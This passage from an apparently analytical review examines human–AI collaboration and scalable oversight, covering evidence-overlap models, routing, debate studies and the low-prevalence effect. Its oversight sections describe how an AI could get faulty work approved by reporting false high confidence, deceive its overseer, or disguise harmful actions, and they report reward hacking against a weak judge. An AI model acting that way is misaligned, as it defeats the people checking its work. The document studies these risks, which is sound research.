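
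Participants who saw two candidate answers tended to favour the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. They adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing a reader to one part of a long story. They did harm on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. With this help, routing still scored 69.3% on the full test set.

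In the second kind of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those for which it had high confidence, and passed the rest to people. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows majority accuracy for some of the sources.

| | People alone | Question split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (20 questions) | 45% | 55% | 30% |
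| Long stories (16) | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Deception (17) | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All 122 questions | 35% | 30% | 38% |

Splitting web-search questions worked because each part was a separate fact that someone could look up. On the stories, people answered almost none of the parts, so the improvement over people alone came from the AI.

The paper's introduction describes no gain on deception, but right answers fell from nine out of 17 to none. In one transcript, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI split this into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When the AI leaves out the question that matters, a person can't make up for it by answering the others correctly.

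### A model of overlapping evidence

Kong and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why an accurate AI can add so little to a person's judgement, and why a person can add so little to the AI's. They treat the evidence on a yes-or-no question as a pool of equally informative clues. The person has some of the clues, the AI has some, and they may share some. Four quantities determine how well the person does with the AI's help:

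- **Capability** (τ) is the amount of evidence someone has. Accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 76.0% and 2 gives 84.1%.
- **Overlap** (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- **Trust** (β) is the weight that the person puts on the AI's evidence relative to the weight they believe is justified. At 1 there is no discount.
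- **Correlation awareness** (α) is the fraction of the overlap that the person recognises. At 0 the person treats the two sources as independent, which is full correlation neglect.

The decision rule uses two weights, like the one for the fact-checkers, but adds the logarithms of the odds of a "yes" instead of multiplying the odds:

final log odds = w_H × (log odds from own evidence) + w_A × (log odds from the AI)

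They answer "yes" if the total is above zero. Someone who recognises the whole overlap and has a trust of 1 uses the best possible weights:

w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) ÷ (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) ÷ (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

Here H stands for the human and A for the AI. With these weights, the person is never less accurate than either source alone. Under full correlation neglect, w_H is 1 and w_A is simply β, however large the overlap. The person's accuracy with the AI's help is then:

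Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) ÷ √(2[τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A]) )

Suppose a person has 100 clues (capability 1) and an AI has 40 (capability 0.4). The person already has 36 of the AI's clues, so the overlap is 0.9. Trust is 1 and correlation neglect is complete, meaning the person ignores the overlap. The person scores 76.0% alone but about 75.2% with the AI's help. The AI adds only four new clues, while the person counts the 36 shared ones twice, which doubles the weight of anything misleading in them. Even the best possible weights would have raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

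With a stronger AI, a person can benefit from the help and still be less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI has 190 clues (capability 1.9) and the person has 95 of them, for an overlap of 0.5. The person now has only five clues that the AI lacks. With help, the person scores about 82.5%, much better than the 76.0% they score without it, but the AI alone scores 83.5%. Counting the 95 shared clues twice lowers accuracy more than the five extra clues raise it.

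### When each arrangement is best

Under full correlation neglect, two thresholds separate the cases. The person does best alone if the AI's capability is below:

(β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β × τ_H

The AI does best alone if its capability is above:

[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] ÷ (4βλ) × τ_H

Between the two, the person with AI help does best. If the first formula gives zero or less, help never lowers the person's accuracy. For a person who scores 76.0% alone, the thresholds correspond to these levels of AI accuracy:

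| Overlap | Trust | Help lowers the person's accuracy if the AI scores below | The AI alone does best if it scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | never | 81.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73.6% | 76.8% |

With high overlap and full trust, combining the person's judgment with the AI's is best only while the AI's accuracy falls within a range of about three percentage points. A more accurate AI can even lower the person's assisted accuracy. At an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 1, it drops from 76.0% to 75.1% when the AI improves from guessing to 65% accuracy, because the person has more evidence to count twice.

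Lower trust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also leaves more of a strong AI's evidence unused. Advising people to trust an AI more is therefore not always right in this model. The harm from a weak AI is small, though. With a trust of 1, the AI's help lowers this person's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, even if the overlap is complete.

Kong and colleagues argue that overlap doesn't have to fall as AI improves. If a person has half the clues in a pool and an AI picks clues from it at random, the person will also have about half of the AI's clues, whether it picks ten or a thousand. If the overlap stays fixed, an AI that keeps improving eventually passes the second threshold, so the researchers call automation inevitable under correlation neglect.

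### Evidence that the AI cannot reach

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which the same six researchers published earlier, in February, also concludes that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But its model allows for clues that the AI can't get, such as something a doctor notices in the examination room. This limits how far the AI can improve, so the AI may never reach the threshold.

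For example, suppose a person has 100 clues, 90 of which the AI can't reach. The AI has all 100 clues that it can reach, including the person's other ten. The person and the AI each score 76.0% alone. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, the person scores 83.0% with AI help, even with full correlation neglect. The AI has already used every clue it can reach, so it can't outscore the pair without a new source of evidence.

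Two independent pieces of evidence can be much stronger together than either is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, the chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1%.

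The February model concerns estimates of a number instead of yes-or-no answers, and measures the average squared error. It has no trust setting, and people neglect the overlap completely. It divides situations by overlap:

- **Below 0.5**, the person with AI help does best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone.
- **From 0.5 up to a second cut-off**, a weak AI makes the person worse, a moderately strong one helps, and a very strong one does best alone.
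- **Above the second cut-off**, the combination is never best. The person should work alone until the AI is more capable, and the AI should work alone after that.

The second cut-off is 0.75 if the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. In Kong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the range of AI capability over which the combination is best becomes very narrow as the overlap grows, but it disappears only when the overlap is complete.

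The models differ because counting evidence twice makes people overconfident. Overconfidence always moves an estimate too far, but it harms a yes-or-no answer only if it changes the answer. Suppose a person and an AI are equally capable and their overlap is 0.9. In Kong and colleagues' model, AI help raises the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.6%. In the February model, with equally informative prior knowledge, it increases the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.53. AI help that slightly improves a reviewer's yes-or-no decisions could therefore make their probability estimates worse.

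### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a 2025 experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They gave an answer and stated their confidence, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

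Workers scored 61.2% alone and 82.4% with help. Whether they added anything to the AI depended on which model they had:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with AI help | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker right, AI wrong | 51 answers | 74 answers |
| Worker wrong, AI right | 89 answers | 66 answers |

GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers it helped, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. The workers behaved almost identically with both models. They gave the right answer on about 38% of the questions GPT-4o got wrong and 33% of those Llama got wrong. They gave a wrong answer on about 9% of the questions GPT-4o got right and 8% of those Llama got right. They lowered accuracy with GPT-4o because it made fewer mistakes for them to correct and gave more right answers for them to overrule.

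The estimate of trust is 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. For example, when the AI's evidence justified 99.5% confidence, workers responded as if it justified only about 82%. The radiologists gave their AI a similar weight, 0.26.

Some of the low weight workers gave the AI's evidence may be a sensible reaction to missing information rather than a lack of trust. The researchers measured that evidence by how often the model got a question right when they asked it up to 50 times. Workers saw only its response, so they couldn't know whether the model would nearly always give the same answer or had just been lucky.

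The data are less informative about the rest of the model. Kong and colleagues reject full correlation neglect, so the two worked cases above show how the mechanism works but don't describe these workers. One estimation method puts correlation awareness at 0.315, and the other puts it at 1, the highest possible value. The methods also differ on which AI overlapped more with people. The more direct method, which the researchers prefer, gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while the other gives 0.48 and 0.37. By subject, the preferred method gives about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning.

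To see what workers would gain by better judging when to trust the AI, the researchers simulated a rule that used the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on the question to choose between the worker's first answer and the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

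### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to project how people would perform with a stronger AI, without recruiting new participants. The experiment had given them an estimate of V(x), people's accuracy at each probability that the AI displays. They asked newer models about 5,000 of the same statements, calibrated the models' probabilities, and calculated how accurate people would be if they responded to each probability as they had in the original experiment.

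GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o without it.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol, no web | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Best routing, with the AI's probability shown | 75.7% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
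| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

People would still decide nearly one statement in seven, but the gain from routing over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (the rounded accuracies in the table give 2.4 and 0.3). People's advantage on the statements they decide shrinks from about five points to between two and three. GPT-5.6 Sol is seldom completely unsure, so most of these statements have probabilities near the edge of the range where people do better, and people's advantage is small there.

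The change is larger if people decide everything. They were projected to beat the AI alone by 0.8 points with GPT-4o, but to fall 3.4 points short of it with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. In the second case, they would keep overruling the AI's confident probabilities, which are usually right.

The projection may overstate even the small remaining gain, because it assumes that people would do as well on statements GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. People's edge over GPT-4o on uncertain statements probably came partly from their access to the web. Statements that GPT-5.6 Sol is still uncertain about after a web search are probably harder, and people searching the same pages would share more of its evidence. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when people and AI rely on the same information.

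Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes also come from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The researchers checked 20 cases in which the model disagreed with the database and found such labels in 12. If that share is typical, the model is wrong on about 5% of the statements rather than 14%, which leaves less for people to correct. Twenty cases are too few for a precise figure.

### Predictions for average accuracy

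The ChatBench results suggest a simple way to predict whether people will raise or lower an AI's accuracy when they make every decision. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its mistakes on which people give the right answer, and *s* the share of its right answers that they replace with wrong ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

People raise accuracy only while *a* is below *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). For both models together, *r* is about 35% and *s* about 8%, so the break-even point is about 81%. Results from Jain and colleagues and from Sekwenz and colleagues implied similar break-even points, about 76% and 80%. The tasks are so different that the agreement may be partly luck.

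If people kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their final answers would be about six points less accurate than the AI's. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people who had seen such an AI at work would learn to overrule it less. To match the AI's accuracy while still correcting 35% of its mistakes, they would have to change fewer than 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

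Routing doesn't have this problem, because a well-designed system can send people fewer items as the AI improves, and eventually none. The gain from routing can't exceed the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 99% of the time, people can add at most one percentage point. To get the full gain, the system would have to send them every item on which they would correct the AI and none on which they would change a right answer to a wrong one. As the AI improves, people's contribution to average accuracy will therefore most likely shrink towards zero under routing and become negative if they decide everything.

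This prediction assumes that people's evidence and habits stay the same while the AI improves. People might do better with practice, as Jain and colleagues' raters did, or with a display that shows them what they missed. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply evidence that people lack, which could improve the combined result even if the AI became no more accurate. People would also keep adding something wherever they have evidence that the AI can't access.

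The prediction also assumes the tasks stay the same. Organisations tend to give harder work to better AI, so its accuracy on that work may rise more slowly than its accuracy on a fixed test. This won't necessarily restore the human contribution, because the new tasks may be harder for people too.

Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 items, and reviewers correct three of its ten mistakes without changing any right answers. Average accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points, but the number of mistakes falls by 30%. If one of the three corrected mistakes would have caused a disaster, the reviewers could be worth many times what they cost.

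## How far results on detectors apply to AI oversight

Human oversight could be worthwhile even if it catches only a few disastrous mistakes. But it is hard to predict from the experiments so far whether people would catch them, because overseeing a stronger AI differs from working with a detector in at least seven ways.

| | Detection and fact-checking experiments | Oversight of a stronger AI | Effect on oversight |
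|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the AI decide | A neutral fallback with known accuracy | The same as skipping the check | Harder |
| Source of errors | Mostly accidental | Possibly deliberate, or a product of training | Harder |
| The AI assistant | Usually unrelated to the source of the item | Possibly the same model, or one with the same blind spots | Harder |
| The truth | Researchers know it and sometimes reveal it | May never come out | Mostly harder |
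| Serious failures | Common | Possibly very rare | Harder |
| Form of help | Often just a score or label | Arguments, critiques and answers to questions | Easier or harder |
| People and models | Mostly lay people, with models from 2023 to 2025 | Probably trained staff, with newer models | Unclear |

### When the AI's answer is no longer a neutral fallback

A newsroom that finds its fact-checkers less accurate than their AI can reasonably let the AI decide, provided someone has compared the AI's verdicts with known answers. An overseer can't do this when the AI itself is under review, because accepting its answer means not reviewing it. Knowing how accurate an AI must be before automation becomes the better choice doesn't help either, because the overseer is still trying to find out how accurate this AI is.

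Confidence-based routing has the same problem. People review only the items on which the AI reports low confidence, so an AI could get faulty work approved without review by deliberately reporting high confidence in it. A second, more trusted model could choose the items instead, but the system would then depend on how well that model recognises the first one's mistakes.

### Mistakes that exploit the reviewer

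A detector's mistakes aren't designed to fool the person using it, even when a forger is trying to fool the detector, but a powerful AI's mistakes might be. The AI could deceive its overseer deliberately. Training could also have a similar effect without any intent, because it rewards every faulty answer that a judge accepts, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training. After an early improvement, the model's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an even weaker judge, this happened sooner.

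The judge in this experiment was an AI that never changed, whereas people can learn to recognise a trick. But the mechanism requires only a judge who makes consistent mistakes, and people make them, for example when they treat a search that finds nothing as strong evidence that an answer is right. Experiments with accidental errors therefore probably overstate how many errors people would catch in the output of a model trained on their approval.

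### An assistant with the same blind spots

An assistant is most useful when it notices what the overseen AI got wrong. Let *c* be the share of the overseen AI's mistakes that fall in a blind spot common to both systems, and *m* the chance that an assistant misses any other mistake. If an overseer uses *k* assistants that all have this blind spot but otherwise err independently, then:

share of mistakes that every assistant misses = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ᵏ

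Suppose *m* is 30%. With no common blind spot, one assistant misses 30% of the mistakes, and three together miss 2.7%. If half of the mistakes fall in a common blind spot, one assistant misses 65%, and three together miss 51%.

Using several different systems can catch many more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a person might have had to sort through many of them to find the 93 errors.

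Copies of one model are less help in checking each other's answers than different models are. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a question in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write research questions about its own answers, most of its questions about wrong answers were unhelpful.

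An AI reviewer, like a human one, can trust a misleading signal. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) built an automated fact-checker for images with captions. It searches for evidence, has two AI agents argue about the result, and lets a third decide. When the researchers added a deepfake detector's verdict and confidence to the evidence, the system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one set of claims and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another.

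In the first set, most false items paired a false caption with an image that showed no sign of manipulation. The detector called such images real, which was often correct, but the fact-checker took this as support for the caption. An overseer could make the same mistake when an assistant correctly reports that a program passes all its tests, but the program also does something harmful that no test covers.

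### Rare failures and missing feedback

In many of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong on a tenth to a half of the items. Serious failures of a well-trained AI may be far rarer, and people are worse at noticing rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and in reading mammograms.

*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) tested this effect on more than 200 people, about half of them forensic science students. Each participant judged whether 100 pairs of fingerprints came from the same person or different people, and learned the correct answer after every pair. Half of the pairs matched for some participants, while 90% matched for the others, which made non-matches rare.

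| | Half of pairs match | 90% of pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs called a match | 45% | 70% |
| Matching pairs called a non-match | 29% | 13% |
| Overall accuracy (calculated from the error rates) | 63% | 81% |

When non-matches were rare, participants missed far more of them. Their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart did not change measurably, but they became more willing to say "match". This was a sensible way to raise their scores, because with the error rates from the first column they would have got only about 69% right on the set in which 90% of pairs matched. But a higher score does not make up for the extra missed non-matches if missing one sends an innocent person to prison.

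The students were as prone to the effect as the untrained participants. Making people compare the prints region by region did not help. Growns and colleagues note that earlier remedies, including explicit warnings and slower responses, had also largely failed, and that the effect occurs among professional baggage screeners and doctors. Only half of the students had any fingerprint training, and Dror and Wertheim found that working examiners make far fewer false identifications. The direction of the change is therefore more relevant to oversight than the error rates.

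Overseers may never learn whether their decisions were right, and this could affect the bias. *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (Growns and Kukucka, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 287 people, only half of whom received feedback. The prevalence effect appeared only in that half, presumably because feedback taught people how common matches were. Overseers without feedback might therefore be less prone to this particular drift towards approving everything. But they would also have no way to learn which warning signs matter, and they might still infer that failures are rare if the assistant rarely flags any.

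Growns, interviewed in *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science?* (Gordon, 2023), suggests adding known non-matches to examiners' casework, but warns that busy laboratories would struggle to find the resources for it. AI developers could similarly plant known failures among the outputs overseers review. This would make failures less rare and provide some feedback, but only on the kinds of failure the developers had thought of.

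### Debate as a reply to the pessimists

A detector's score gives a reviewer little to examine, while a language model can offer reasons, quote sources and answer questions. This makes oversight easier if the overseer can check what the model says, but harder if the model is merely persuasive. Supporters of debate argue that a second model with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes could help the overseer tell sound answers from merely persuasive ones.

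*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provided encouraging early evidence. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Human debaters, many from a university debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short quotations that software had verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. Judges also learned the correct answer after each session, which real overseers could seldom expect.

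Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. People reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, without feedback after their initial training. In tests with AI judges, making debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive lowered it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

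Later studies used factual claims on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. The newest study, by Carro and colleagues (October 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

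| | Before debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | about 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

In the newest study, the gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be, because each group had fewer than 100 people. Group votes, which combined several people's judgements and gave more weight to confident answers, rose in accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. AI judges, which could make oversight much cheaper, did not benefit reliably from debate.

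### Which baselines the methods beat

All four studies compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time. None tested human judges with open consultancy, which is harder for debate to beat because the AI picks its own side and is usually right.

The results from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how debate would compare with it. Their judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, consultancy should give an accuracy of:

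37 + 47*a* per cent

When *a* is about 0.7, this equals the 70.1% that people reached with debate. If the AI chose the right side more often than that, consultancy would do better than debate. The estimate assumes that the AI's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the wrong answers the researchers told it to defend. Its own mistakes may be harder to spot, because they tend to occur on difficult questions.

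The other studies had similar results. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the stories got 92.5% of the questions right. If the debating model's own answers were about as good, people would have done better by accepting them than by judging debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, five AI models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate, compared with 57.6% for people after a debate.

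*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* provides the clearest direct comparison of open consultancy and debate, using AI judges. In open consultancy, where one model argues for the answer it chose, judges accepted that answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. Debate was less accurate overall than open consultancy when only the debaters could see the source text. On other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and debate was less accurate with weaker judges.

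So debate has beaten open consultancy at catching wrong answers, at least with AI judges, but not at average accuracy. Open consultancy is the better baseline if the overseer expects the AI to usually try to be right. But Michael and colleagues chose a consultant who is wrong half the time to represent a worst case, in which training has rewarded the AI for sounding truthful. Always accepting the AI's answer would then be dangerous, and debate's advantage over this weaker baseline is worth having.

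AI critics have also outperformed unaided people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, then compared the critic with other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The critic caught substantially more bugs than they did. Contractors who used the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

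People therefore improved even a stronger critic's output by removing its false alarms. But they seldom added comments of their own, so a bug that the critic missed would probably have stayed in the code. The experiment included nothing like open consultancy, in which the model that wrote the code would defend it. McAleese and colleagues also found hundreds of errors in training data that earlier reviewers had rated flawless, which suggests that human review without a critic's help misses many errors.

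Debate may be more useful in training than as an aid to a single decision. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. No human judges took part, so it is unclear whether people would also need critiques to be kept short.

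*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee against even the worst-case debater for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those in which small errors in intermediate judgements don't change the answer. The paper also proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about human judgement. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about people that a judge with a consistent bias may not meet.

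### Experts and newer models

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from lay people. Experts know more but can still miss most of an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, which fits Litvak's finding that omissions are hard to notice.

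Newer models could provide better critiques, but the models under review improve too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate was the most successful method, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger. Elasky and colleagues themselves found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Progress in AI will therefore help overseers only if critics keep up with the systems they criticise and people can follow the critiques.

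### When distrust is worth its cost

Most of these experiments treat rejecting good advice as being as bad as accepting bad advice. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would do serious harm. Blocking a sound action counts as a loss of one unit, and approving a harmful one counts as a loss of *H* units. A sceptical overseer rejects 44% of the harmful actions and 10% of the sound ones, the rates at which the experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with wrong and right assessments.

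| What the overseer does | Correct decisions | Cost if *H* = 10 | Cost if *H* = 100 | Cost if *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99.0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejects 10% at random | 89.2% | 189 | 999 | 9,099 |
| Is sceptical, as described | 89.5% | 155 | 659 | 5,699 |
| Rejects everything | 1.0% | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The sceptical overseer makes about ten times as many mistakes as one who approves everything, but does better if allowing a harmful action is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a sound one. Above about 159 times, rejecting everything is better still, which in practice means not using the AI for this work until someone finds a better check.

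Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the overseer rejects, and *f* the share of sound actions that the overseer rejects. Scepticism is cheaper than approving everything if:

*H* > (*f* ÷ *c*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, *H* would have to be above about 227 for scepticism to be worthwhile. This threshold is lower if the overseer can send a suspicious action for further tests instead of blocking it. If the delay then loses only a tenth of a unit for a sound action, the threshold falls to a tenth of its previous value.

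Under-reliance helps here only because the overseer rejects a larger share of harmful actions than of sound ones. Rejecting 10% at random beats approving everything only when *H* is above 99, and in that case rejecting everything is even better. If an AI disguised its harmful actions well enough, even an expert's scepticism would be no better than random rejection.
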